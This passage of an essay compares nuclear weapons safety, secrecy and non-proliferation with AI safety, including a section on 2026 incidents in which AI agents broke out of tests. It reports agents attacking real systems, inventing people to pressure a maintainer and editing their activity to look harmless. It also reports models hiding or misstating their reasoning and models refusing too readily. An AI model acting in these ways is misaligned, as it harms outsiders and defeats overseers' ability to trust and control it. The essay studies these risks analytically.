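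Guo and Tomlinson recommend logging the model's answers and using AI to screen questions for suspicious patterns. Developers can also hide the model's written reasoning, which is particularly useful for training a copy. These measures make distillation slower and more expensive but can't prevent it completely, because a rival's good questions look much like those of customers, who pay for the answers.

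## Preventing accidents and unauthorised use

Guards and isolated networks can keep thieves away from a warhead or an AI model, but they can't keep a bomb from exploding in a plane crash or an AI agent from attacking a stranger's computer during a test.

American weapons designers follow what they call the always/never rule. According to the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, a nuclear weapon must always detonate on its target when the president authorises it, and never anywhere else or for any other reason. These requirements conflict because every switch that blocks an accidental explosion can also break and leave the weapon useless in a war. The Army resisted an extra safety switch on missile warheads in the late 1950s for this reason, according to *One in a Million, Given the Accident* by Weaver, an engineer at Sandia National Laboratories, which designs the electrical and safety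 parts of American warheads.

With the earliest bombs, crews kept the nuclear material apart from the rest of the weapon until shortly before use, so a crash could set off only the conventional explosives. In the late 1950s the United States moved to sealed weapons with the nuclear material already inside. These took less time to prepare, but only switches now prevented a crash from causing a nuclear explosion.

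### The Goldsboro crash

In January 1961 a B-52 bomber carrying two hydrogen bombs broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina. Each bomb had a yield of nearly four megatons, about 250 times that of the Hiroshima bomb.

One bomb came down under its parachute and went through almost every step of a real attack. The twisting fuselage pulled out a safety pin that could only be removed sideways. A generator then powered the bomb, pressure switches registered the fall, a timer ran, and on impact a crush switch sent the signal to fire. The signal got no further because the crew's arming switch was still set to "safe".

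The other bomb's parachute did not open, so its timer never ran and its high-voltage battery stayed off. But the impact turned its arming switch to "armed", according to the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014). The impact also broke the contacts inside the switch, which the bomb would have needed to explode.

*The final switch* (Wellerstein, 2013) quotes an internal Sandia film in which engineers describe the first bomb's fall in two ways. Some people could say that the bomb worked exactly as designed, and others that all but one of its switches had operated. Both are true, but the second is a better guide to the next crash. According to the film, arming switches of this kind had moved by accident in some 30 other incidents. If, hypothetically, one switch in 1,000 was in the wrong position at any time, a crash like this had a 1 in 1,000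 chance of causing a four-megaton explosion.

The bomb had four safety devices. If each fails one time in 100, all four fail together one time in 100 million, but only if the failures are independent. At Goldsboro, the break-up of the aircraft defeated three of the devices at once, largely because engineers had built them to recognise a drop from a bomber and the break-up caused such a drop.

### One in a million, one in a billion

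The American government had no agreed limit for this risk in 1961. An early Pentagon study had assumed that the public would put up with accidental nuclear explosions about as often as major natural disasters. It recommended a limit of 1 in 100,000 a year for hydrogen bombs and 1 in 125 a year for atomic bombs. Other studies counted per weapon or per decade, so nobody could easily tell whether a given design was safe enough. In 1968 Carl Walske, the defense secretary's assistant for atomic energy, set limits that are essentially still in force:

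| Situation | Highest allowed chance of a nuclear explosion | Counted per |
|---|---|---|
| Normal storage and handling | 1 in a billion | Weapon lifetime |
| Crash, fire or other abnormal conditions | 1 in a million | Weapon in each accident |
| The conventional explosives go off at a single point | 1 in a million | Each such event |

The first two limits apply before the weapon receives its arming signals. The third, one-point safety, is possible because the explosives around the core have to squeeze it evenly to start a chain reaction. A bullet or a fire is likely to set them off at only one point, which should blow the core apart without a nuclear yield greater than four pounds of TNT.

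The United States had about 30,000 warheads in 1968. If all of them had only just met the first limit, the chance of any accidental explosion in normal conditions would have been about 3 in 100,000 over their lifetimes. The National Security Archive describes the standard differently, as a yearly chance of one in a million for an arsenal of at least 10,000 weapons. The two versions agree for normal conditions if a weapon lasts ten years, but they agree for accidents only if about one weapon a year is in a crash or a fire.

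Engineers could not confirm by testing that fewer than one crash in a million would cause a nuclear explosion. To be 95% sure, they would have to crash about three million bombs without an explosion. Sandia's engineers therefore tried to learn how the parts failed. They found that fire could melt circuit boards and create new connections, and that an impact could force switches shut. They filled a "burned board room" with the wreckage to show visiting officials.

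Their solution was to enclose the parts that cause detonation in a barrier that blocks electricity. Power can get in only through strong links, switches that open for one complicated pattern of pulses and lock if they receive a wrong one. The weapon also contains weak links, parts it needs to explode, which melt in a fire well before the barrier does. Two independent strong links, each of which fails one time in 1,000, together meet the one-in-a-million limit. But if a single fault could defeat both, as in the Goldsboro problem, and did so one time in 10,000, the weapon would miss the limit by a factor of 100.

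By 1990 only half the stockpile had these features. In the mid-1970s Sandia's experts found they could not calculate how unsafe some older weapons were, but senior officials decided that more studies and gradual replacement would be enough, since no weapon had ever gone off by accident. A change in operations took effect much faster. The United States stopped keeping armed bombers in the air around the clock the day after a bomber with four hydrogen bombs crashed in Greenland in January 1968.

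### Coded locks

Strong links protect against accidents, but a person who knows how to arm the weapon can get past them. Many American weapons therefore also have a permissive action link, a lock that prevents arming until someone enters the right code. The United States introduced these locks in the early 1960s, partly because of the weapons it kept at allied bases in Europe. American inspectors had found a foreign pilot sitting in a loaded aircraft on a runway, with one young American sentry to stop him from taking off without permission. Later versions disable the weapon after too many wrong codes, and they sit so deep inside it that a thief who tried to bypass them would probably wreck the bomb.

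According to a popular story, the secret code for American missiles was 00000000 for years. *The secret code is 00000000* (Bellovin, 2004) points out that the story confuses permissive action links with a separate system that controls launches. Even so, a lock can't prevent unauthorised use by a crew if everyone on it knows the code.

A permissive action link prevents someone who has a nuclear weapon from using it without the right code. Encryption can protect model weights in the same way, since a thief can't use the stolen file without the key. But a developer has to supply the key to run the model, and encryption does nothing to limit how the model behaves once it is running.

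### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

The Manhattan Project also faced the possibility of an accident that would kill everyone. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that the heat of an atomic bomb might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing more heat and spreading the reaction around the planet. According to Nautilus, Hans Bethe, who led the project's theoretical work, found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculation and told an interviewer in 1982 that he "didn't believe it from the first minute". Bethe estimated that the bomb would not get hot enough to start the reaction. But nobody had measured the relevant reactions, so physicists could not say that igniting the atmosphere was impossible, according to Physics Today.

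Teller and two colleagues wrote up the fuller argument in 1946, a year after the first test. They compared the energy that fusion would add to a patch of hot air with the energy the air would lose as radiation, because the reaction can spread only if the gains exceed the losses. Even with generous assumptions about the reactions, the losses were always larger, by a factor of at least about 1.6. That smallest margin occurred at temperatures roughly a thousand times higher than those inside a fission bomb. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes their conclusion that no self-sustaining reaction was "likely to be started".

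The report gives no probability. The well-known figure of three in a million comes from an interview with Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, that the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959. By Buck's account, Compton would have stopped the work if the chance of ignition had been more than about three in a million, and the calculated chance was slightly lower. Bethe rejected this and insisted that ignition was impossible. Retellings have also garbled the number; for example, dev.ua gives it as slightly less than 1 in 3 million, about a ninth of Compton's figure.

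If the number meant anything, it was probably the chance that the physicists had made a mistake, which is hard to calculate. In 1954 scientists at the same laboratory overlooked a reaction in one form of lithium, and a bomb they expected to yield about 6 megatons yielded 15.

In 2025 Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who campaigns for AI safety, proposed that AI developers calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that people will lose control of a superintelligent system. He put it at 90% for a highly advanced AI, according to The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025). PC Gamer quoted him as saying, "It's not enough to say 'we feel good about it'." Tegmark hopes that if several companies agree on a number, it will create political pressure for shared safety rules.

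The bomb's designers could compare heating with cooling because they knew the laws that govern both. AI developers have no such laws, so a Compton constant would depend on assumptions about how capable the system is and how well people can supervise it. Informed groups' estimates of the probability of existential catastrophe from AI already differ by a factor of about 170. Publishing the number would still be useful, because it would commit a company to a claim that outsiders could challenge. It would also make Compton's limit of three in a million awkward to apply. Even the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament, who were relatively relaxed about AI, put the chance of extinction from AI at 0.38%, which is more than 1,200 times higher than that limit.

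### AI agents that attacked real targets

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced about a week apart that their models had broken out of test environments and got into real computer systems without permission. Fortune (2026) reported that both companies paused some of their tests while they added monitoring. OpenAI's case included an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic attributed the three incidents it reported to a misconfigured test environment that let the models reach the internet. Anthropic had deliberately turned off safeguards against hacking to measure what the models could do.

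Anthropic investigated and found two recurring faults. Claude tended to disregard or misread evidence that it was on the real internet, and it was willing to do harm while narrowly pursuing a task. In the case that worried the company most, Claude Mythos 5 went to great lengths to upload malicious software to a public repository.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found similar behaviour in its own tests. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 attempts by seven models at a simulated hacking exercise. In ten of the attempts, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence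 of real harm.

These agents had not escaped. AISI had given them internet access, switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking and not told them to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that the exercise had no legitimate solution, but agents behaved this way even in some runs where they had everything they needed. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of noticing it, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier.

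AISI could not yet say how far the agents understood that their targets were real, because the evidence was mixed. When someone publicly challenged the malicious code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered taking on a new identity, but it might have done the same if it thought the people were characters in an exercise. Anthropic said the incident showed the need for a wider discussion of how to test capable agents safely, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). Anthropic also brought in METR, an independent AI evaluator, to review its own incidents, and AISI planned a similar review.

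The security levels for model weights mostly concern outside attackers and disloyal employees, whereas in these incidents the danger came from the model itself. A bomb can also go off inside a guarded bunker, but lightning doesn't produce one pulse pattern after another until a strong link opens. An agent with a difficult task keeps looking for ways around a barrier, and if each attempt has a 1% chance of working, 100 independent attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success. The barriers around an agent also need to fail independently, which is hard to guarantee. In AISI's tests, one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used, so a developer who has one copy of a model watch another can't assume that they will fail separately.

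### Doubts about the strongest models

Anthropic and OpenAI have not released their most capable models. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, an Axios report based on more than two dozen sources, Mills (2026) writes that many employees of the two companies no longer believe the strongest internal models can be safely released. The sources said those models have been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests, and that some have hidden their reasoning or written misleading accounts of it. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others think the companies should stop training new models. Staff are also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

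OpenAI answered that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." It added that it might slow down or hold back even at a cost, and that it had already delayed the training of one model to improve security.

The sources are anonymous, and "many" could mean a few dozen people or most of the staff. Anthropic's answer nevertheless supports part of their concern. Customers can't misuse a model that is kept off the market, but the model still runs internally, often with access to valuable systems. In August Anthropic disclosed "Model 2", which it had no plans to release but which its staff used heavily for programming and for work by agents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Unlike a warhead in storage, which does nothing until someone arms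 it, an internal model is in use every day and constantly exposed to accidents, like a bomber on airborne alert.

### Is current testing good enough?

There is no accepted numerical standard for the chance that an AI system acts against its operators' wishes. Walske could set one for warheads because a nuclear explosion is a single, well-defined event, while "harmful action by an agent" covers everything from deleting the wrong file to starting a war. The always/never conflict is also messier for AI, because a model that is too cautious stops being useful. One complaint about Anthropic's first Fable and Mythos releases was that they refused requests too readily, as Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) noted when the company updated them.

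AI is easier to test than a bomb in one respect, because a developer can run a model on three million tasks, far more than the number of bombs anyone could crash-test. If none of the tasks went badly wrong, the developer could be 95% confident that the failure rate on tasks of that kind was below one in a million. That rate might still be too high, since a billion tasks a day would produce up to 1,000 failures, though most would presumably be minor. A harder problem is making the test tasks resemble real ones and ensuring that the model behaves as it would if it did not suspect a test.

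People who think existing testing is adequate for now can point out that the worst behaviour appeared with safeguards off, in configurations that customers can't buy. The tests also revealed it before anyone was seriously harmed, and AISI responded by tightening internet access, introducing live monitoring and auditing its past tests for similar behaviour. Tests have changed release decisions too. OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical hacking ability, and later gave only trusted testers initial access to the most powerful of those abilities. Anthropic said in August that it did not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its own risk report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

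The Astra decision, however, was mainly about what a model can do, which is easier to measure than whether it will misbehave when it gets the chance. AISI calls testing for misbehaviour "a significantly harder scientific problem" and says such tests are "still nascent". The hidden reasoning that Mills reports would also make a good result harder to trust. Marks, a researcher quoted by Fortune (2026), said that nobody yet knows how to align such systems dependably and that current methods can only "nudge AIs towards better behavior". The absence of serious harm is the same evidence that reassured officials about untested bombs in the 1970s. AISI says that in several cases serious harm was only narrowly avoided, through human vigilance, and that no technical barrier would reliably stop a more capable agent.

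Existing tests are good at showing that a model is capable of something dangerous, but they can't show that dangerous behaviour is rare. Such testing may be enough for a public model with its safeguards on and limited access to other systems. It is much less convincing for the strongest internal models, which are more capable and which outsiders can seldom examine. Until better tests exist, the most dependable measure is probably to put models in fewer situations where they can go wrong, as ending airborne alert did for nuclear weapons. AISI now requires its researchers to justify internet access for each test instead of granting it by default.

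## Secrecy about how it is done

Guards and locks protect a bomb or a file of model weights from theft, but someone who knows how to make one doesn't have to steal it. The United States therefore tried to keep the design of nuclear weapons secret too, first through voluntary silence among physicists and later through a law that makes some ideas secret as soon as anyone has them. Some people now want AI developers to guard their training methods as carefully.

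### Physicists who stopped publishing

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in New York, was among the first to ask for secrecy. In December 1938 chemists in Berlin had discovered that uranium nuclei split when neutrons hit them. If each split released more than one neutron on average, a chain reaction might follow, and perhaps a bomb. In February 1939 Szilard asked Frédéric Joliot in Paris not to publish measurements of how many neutrons each split released. Joliot's team published anyway, and in April it announced a figure of 3.5 (the modern figure is about 2.5). Within days two scientists in Hamburg wrote to the German military about a new explosive.

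Szilard did better in 1940, when his colleague Enrico Fermi reluctantly withheld a measurement showing that pure graphite absorbs very few neutrons and would suit a reactor. In Germany, Walther Bothe tested impure graphite and got a discouraging result, and the German project came to depend on scarce heavy water. Secrecy may not have been the reason, though popular accounts often treat this as its great success in the atomic field. Another German physicist warned the army that impurities might explain Bothe's result, and officials may simply have thought that purifying graphite would cost too much. Katja Grace, who studied Szilard's efforts for lessons about AI, found limited or ambiguous success at best, according to Hatz. Grace thought the efforts probably helped bring about the censorship that followed.

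By late 1940 American journals were sending papers on nuclear fission to a committee of physicists, who held many of them back. In early 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov looked through foreign journals for responses to his own work and noticed that the leading physicists in the field had stopped publishing. He concluded from this that the Americans must be working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin to say so.

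### Compartments and spies

General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, divided it into compartments, so that each worker was supposed to know only what the job required. About 130,000 people worked on the project at its peak. Most of those who enriched uranium in Tennessee only learned what the uranium was for when they heard about Hiroshima. The laboratory at Los Alamos was a partial exception, because its director, Robert Oppenheimer, insisted that physicists would solve problems faster if they could discuss them. The two spies who gave away the most about the bomb's design both worked there.

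Klaus Fuchs, a German-born member of the British team at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945, including its dimensions and how the explosives squeeze the core. Theodore Hall, an American who arrived at Los Alamos at 18, separately passed on the principle of the same design. Having two sources mattered because Soviet officials suspected a trick. Fuchs confessed in 1950 and spent nine years in prison. The FBI identified Hall from decrypted Soviet cables but never charged him, probably because a trial would have revealed that the Americans could read the cables.

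The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, was a close copy of the Nagasaki bomb. A US congressional committee concluded in 1951 that spying had saved the Soviet Union at least 18 months. The historian David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), thought Soviet scientists could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without spying. On that estimate, perfect secrecy would have extended the American monopoly from four years to six or seven.

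The gain was limited because a design is useless without plutonium. The Soviet Union had Fuchs's description in 1945 but had to find uranium, build reactors and extract the plutonium, which took most of the four years. A later American experiment also suggests that the design was the easier part. Starting in 1964, the Livermore weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public information. By 1967 they had a design that the laboratory's experts thought would work.

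According to the historian Alex Wellerstein, quoted by Los Alamos National Laboratory, Oppenheimer believed by 1946 that international control "had to be based on something other than secrecy", so American planners concentrated on uranium.

### Secret from the moment it exists

Congress nevertheless made secrecy permanent in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. Government information usually becomes secret only when an official decides that it should be. Under the Act, information about the design of nuclear weapons or the production of fissile material is secret automatically, until the government decides to release it. People call such information "born secret". The government interprets the rule as covering even a design that somebody works out at home without ever seeing a classified document.

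Howard Morland, a freelance journalist with little scientific training, tested that reading in 1979. He had pieced together roughly how a hydrogen bomb works from published sources, interviews and tours of weapons plants, and wrote it up for *The Progressive*, a small magazine in Wisconsin. The government sued, and in March a federal judge blocked publication, partly because he thought that wrongly allowing it might lead to nuclear annihilation. In September a newspaper in Madison printed a letter by another amateur, Charles Hansen, with much the same information. The government dropped the case and *The Progressive* ran the article. No higher court decided whether the born-secret rule violates freedom of speech.

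By suing, the government delayed the article by six months, but it also showed every reader that Morland was close to the truth. At least four other countries already had hydrogen bombs. The article made little difference to a state with no fissile material, and would have made little to one with plenty of it and good physicists.

### The argument for keeping training methods secret

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for secrecy about AI in *Situational Awareness*, an essay series from June 2024. He thought the leading American developers were giving away their most valuable ideas through careless security, and he used the graphite story as his example of what secrecy could achieve.

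Aschenbrenner's argument starts from the fact that developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing. He put this progress at about half an order of magnitude a year, or roughly threefold in one year and tenfold in two. A rival two years behind on ideas but otherwise equal therefore needs ten times as many chips to get the same result. If the leader's data centre cost $10 billion, stealing those ideas would save the rival up to $90 billion.

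Stolen weights give a thief a single finished model, which will be out of date in a year or so. Training methods would help the thief train later models. They are also harder to protect, because an engineer could explain an important one in a conversation.

The history of the atomic bomb supports Aschenbrenner's view that such ideas are hard to protect, since Fuchs could carry what mattered in his head. It gives less support to his view of how much they are worth, because Soviet scientists had the explanation and still needed four years to build a bomb. An AI company with enough chips and good engineers could try out a stolen idea within weeks, so the explanation should be worth more in AI than it was for the bomb. A rival short of chips would be closer to the Soviet position, although it would especially want a method that saves computing. A large training run also requires a lot of know-how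 that can't be passed on in a conversation, such as how to keep tens of thousands of chips working together and what to do when the run goes wrong.

### What developers publish and what they hold back

Leading AI developers have become much more secretive since the early 2020s. OpenAI described GPT-3 in detail in 2020. When it announced GPT-4 in 2023, it declined to give the model's size, design, training data or the amount of computing used to train it, citing competition and safety. Developers of the strongest American models now usually publish long reports on what a model can do and how it behaved in safety tests, but little about how they trained it. Developers of open-weight models usually explain more, and anyone can examine the models themselves.

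Keeping a method secret is different from limiting access to an ability. Axios reported that OpenAI let only trusted testers use the strongest hacking abilities of its Astra model. Competitors would have learned almost nothing about how to build such a model whether or not OpenAI restricted access.

Developers also have to decide whether to publish what their models discover. In July 2026 Anthropic published two attacks that its researchers had found with Claude Mythos Preview. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes one that significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and another on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected any system in use, so Anthropic had little reason to keep them secret. A few months later, Anthropic and OpenAI had findings that affected systems already in use.

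### The cryptography findings of December 2026

Much of the encryption on the internet relies on mathematical problems that are easy to set and very hard to solve. RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography are especially common. A large quantum computer could break both, so organisations were already moving gradually to post-quantum cryptography, which relies on different problems.

In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said that while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always been there. The companies said that the findings do not affect the American post-quantum standards and are not an immediate threat to the public. They told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They did not name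 the algorithms, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They are moving their own systems to the post-quantum standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned.

Three days earlier, the NSA (the National Security Agency, which both breaks codes and protects American ones) and two other agencies had said in a joint statement that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use, but that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". On the same day, the NSA separately issued an advisory urging the operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum encryption (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Both messages could be right, though they sound contradictory. The NSA warned in the advisory that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information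 to decrypt later (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). Keeping the attack secret delays that decryption but doesn't recover the files already stolen.

Other agencies added little. On 3 December NIST (2026) expressed confidence in its post-quantum standards and urged a faster transition. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre learned of the discovery from the Americans through classified channels. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the centre's chief technology officer told journalists the discovery was new and valid but would not identify the algorithms. The Anthropic research in the title, published on 30 November, was an attack on the mathematics behind the new standards that outside cryptographers considered interesting but harmless. The two announcements in one week, one public and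 one secret, confused many people.

*Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects the guesses that outsiders immediately began making. The head of Cloudflare, a large internet company, had received a briefing and advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography were affected. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, looked at which algorithms the NSA was telling operators to remove and inferred an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves. The security writer Bruce Schneier heard from a source he trusted that one such curve was broken, which to cryptographers may mean only that it is weaker than it should be. None of this is confirmed. But Valsorda relied only on official advice, and it is hard to see how the government could have avoided giving him that clue, since it has to tell people which algorithms to stop using in order to protect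 them.

Reuters then reported that the NSA wanted to go further. Its story, carried by Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), cited two anonymous sources who said that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already paused AI-based research on cryptography at the agency's request. The NSA was reportedly considering requiring people in the AI industry to hold security clearances for sensitive work of this kind. It also wanted a first look at significant findings and limits on what customers could do with the models. Two days later, Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, reported that the agency disputed the accounts of a pause. Outsiders cannot tell how far the two versions conflict, because the NSA might not regard a halt to one line of research as slowing AI.

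The rules in the Reuters story, if they took effect, would be the closest thing yet to a born-secret rule for AI. One of the sources said that some non-American cryptographers could have their own work classified and no longer be allowed to read it. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has accepted that the government should decide "who sees what when" in this field, but he called encryption a bit of a special case and did not extend the point to training methods.

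### What secrecy costs

Secrecy makes a discovery harder for outsiders to check. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reported that experts, who were relying on public information, saw no evidence AI had cracked modern encryption, on the same day that the British agency called the discovery valid. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on the cryptographer Matthew Green's blog, explains that how much secrecy interferes with checking depends on the kind of attack. The HAWK attack runs in a few hours against a weakened version of the scheme, so Anthropic could share the code and let anyone confirm that it recovers keys. An attack that is faster than previous ones but still far too slow to carry out needs a proof, and even when a computer checks the proof, human experts often have to confirm that the theorem means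 what it should. A company with a complete break could convince outsiders without revealing the method, by sending back the private key that matches a public key they had chosen, but it couldn't do this with an attack that is too slow to run.

Secrecy also keeps safety techniques from the people who need them. If one developer learned how to stop its agents from attacking strangers' computers and told nobody, its competitors' agents could still attack them. In 1962 American officials publicly described their coded locks for nuclear weapons, hoping that the Soviet Union would adopt something similar. That was fairly safe because the basic idea was simple. Hatz describes a study by Jeffrey Ding, who found that more complex safety technology is harder to share, because each side has to reveal sensitive details to explain it and so needs to trust the other. Most AI safety methods seem to be of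 this complex kind, since a developer can hardly explain how it trains a model to behave well without revealing a good deal about the rest of its training.

Recruitment would suffer too. American AI companies employ experts from all over the world, and under the NSA's proposals they would have to seek exemptions or limit important research to American staff. Secrecy would also put off the many researchers who care about publishing. Excluding foreigners from Los Alamos would have kept out one spy, the German-born Fuchs, but not Hall, who was from New York.

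When two rivals both keep their progress secret, each has to guess how far the other has got. Fear of a German bomb drove many of the scientists on the Manhattan Project, and the American work continued even after Allied investigators found in late 1944 that Germany was not close to building one. The 1946 law also cut Britain off from research that its own scientists had contributed to. In the cryptography case, Soghoian asks whether the NSA already knew about the weaknesses. Only people with access to classified information can answer that, and foreign governments that rely on the same algorithms have no reason to assume that the NSA did not know.

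Secrecy can also mislead the government that imposes it. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) shows how Groves used his control of information to win arguments. He believed the American monopoly would last for many years, mainly because he thought the Soviet Union lacked good uranium ore. Vannevar Bush, James Conant and Szilard disagreed, but the secrecy rules stifled the debate, and President Truman accepted Groves's view. Military planners didn't know how many bombs the United States had. A January 1946 plan to attack 17 Soviet cities assumed 196 bombs, but the country had only about seven at the end of that year.

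The public was in an even worse position to judge. In a September 1945 survey that Zaidi and Dafoe cite, about 70% of Americans did not want to share the secret of the bomb, though 90% thought the country could not keep it for long. In February 1946, news of Soviet spying reduced support for international control, partly because people without fuller information panicked more easily. In January 1950, Truman decided to develop the hydrogen bomb after officials and scientists had argued about it for months, almost entirely in private. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that secrecy harms decision-making and trust, though they allow that it sometimes helps negotiators make concessions that a hostile public would punish, as in Richard Nixon's opening to China.

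Secrecy seems to do less harm when the secret is narrow. Hiding the details of one attack for a year prevents a few experts from checking it, while hiding how companies train their most powerful models would leave voters, most officials and most scientists unable to judge whether those companies were being careful.

### How long a secret could last

A secret stops being useful when somebody leaks it or when somebody else makes the same discovery. Leaks were the main limit on how long the secret of the atomic bomb lasted. Soviet scientists would have needed six or seven years on their own, and spies cut that to four. In AI, rivals may make the same discovery so soon that preventing leaks would keep it secret for very little extra time.

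If five developers would each reach a certain result independently, at a random time in the same year, the second would get there two months after the first on average. Perfect secrecy could then give the leader only those two months. Real developers are less evenly matched, and the gap could be much longer for an idea that only one of them is pursuing. But recent examples point towards months. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, without explaining how it had trained it. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which did about as well on mathematics and programming, and published its training method. OpenAI suspected that DeepSeek had learned partly from the answers of OpenAI's models, which would mean that selling access to them had weakened the secret. Knowing that o1 was possible must have helped too, as Hiroshima helped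 physicists everywhere by proving that a bomb would work.

Two companies also found weaknesses in cryptography separately within a few months. Because they are withholding the dates, nobody outside the companies can say how far apart the discoveries were. Soghoian told Reuters that foreign companies would do the research that Americans could not. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he said. One of the Reuters sources said that the pause had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months and mentioned estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind. If those figures are right and Chinese developers kept working, the pause erased about two-thirds of the American lead in this field. Anthropic and OpenAI pointed out that American labs are not the only ones doing this work, and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries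 from finding the same things.

A few months can still help if defenders use them. The known remedy for the weaknesses in cryptography is to switch to the new standards, and every system that switches before an attacker works out the method is better protected, at least for information sent after the switch. Soghoian worries that a rushed switch will bring down important systems. That is a reason to tell the people making the switch more about which systems to move first, and perhaps to brief independent cryptographers and let them speak publicly.

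Secrecy about training methods offers no such remedy when the wait ends. Defenders of this secrecy mostly hope that a lead would give the front-runner time to make its models safe before anyone catches up. Hatz reports that Toby Ord considered this plan in light of the history of the atomic bomb and rejected it. Ord expects that even with security as good as that of Los Alamos, the key ideas would leak and rival teams would stay close behind. A developer that put off safety work until just before it built its most powerful system would then have very little time to do it. With a 90-day lead, it would have to finish in that time what it had failed to do in the years before, without help from outside researchers who lacked a clearance.

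## Limiting spread: uranium, chips, treaties and threats of sabotage

Even with a stolen design, the Soviet Union had to spend years making plutonium. Governments that want to stop nuclear weapons from spreading have therefore concentrated on the material more than the knowledge. Some people want to limit the spread of AI in a similar way, by controlling advanced chips.

Natural uranium contains only about 0.7% uranium-235, the form that can sustain the chain reaction in a bomb, and bomb designers usually want around 90%. The rest is almost all uranium-238, which behaves the same way chemically and is only about 1% heavier, so enrichment plants have to separate the two a little at a time, usually by spinning uranium gas in thousands of centrifuges. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, counts 25 kg of uranium-235 as roughly enough for a bomb. Getting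 that much takes about six tonnes of natural uranium and about a year of continuous work by 5,000 centrifuges of the crude type that Iran first installed.

Plutonium is no easier to make. It forms inside a reactor, and a chemical plant then has to extract it from fuel so radioactive that workers handle it by remote control. Satellites can detect a reactor's heat, and the extraction releases krypton gas that instruments can detect from far away. A country that starts from nothing needs years of work and usually foreign equipment, so other countries have many chances to notice.

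### The Baruch Plan

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), a plan that Oppenheimer and a few other advisers drew up for the State Department, argued that the world could control atomic energy because it depends on uranium. Control would be vastly harder if people could get atomic energy from clay or iron. The advisers believed that rich deposits of uranium occur only under very special geological conditions, so a control agency would have a limited area to watch. They wanted the controls to cover thorium too. Thorium can't sustain a chain reaction alone, but a country with a fair amount of smuggled uranium could use it to make more bomb material.

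*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* began as a search for a reliable inspection system, but it concluded that inspectors could not give enough security while countries ran their own nuclear plants. It said a good plan had to produce clear danger signals early enough for other countries to act. It therefore proposed a United Nations authority that would own all the uranium and do all the dangerous work itself. A country that opened its own enrichment plant would then be breaking the rules, whatever it claimed the plant was for.

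The authority would spread its plants across several countries, so that no country would hold them all if the system collapsed. It would also supply power stations with "denatured" fuel that nobody could use in a bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that such fuel is not technically possible, though the advisers believed it was.

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier who knew little about atomic energy, to present the plan. On 14 June 1946, Baruch told the UN commission, "We are here to make a choice between the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005). Baruch had changed the plan in ways that made it harder for the Soviet Union to accept. Countries that broke the rules would face swift punishment, possibly including atomic attack, and no member of the Security Council could veto it. The plan would start with a survey of Soviet uranium, while the United States would keep its bombs until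 much later.

Henry Wallace, the American secretary of commerce, objected that the Soviet Union had only two bargaining advantages: the Americans did not know how far its research had got or how much uranium it had. Baruch was asking it to reveal both before the United States decided whether to continue. The Soviet counterproposal reversed the order by requiring countries to destroy all atomic bombs within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each country would punish violations under its own laws. In December, ten members of the commission voted for Baruch's plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto.

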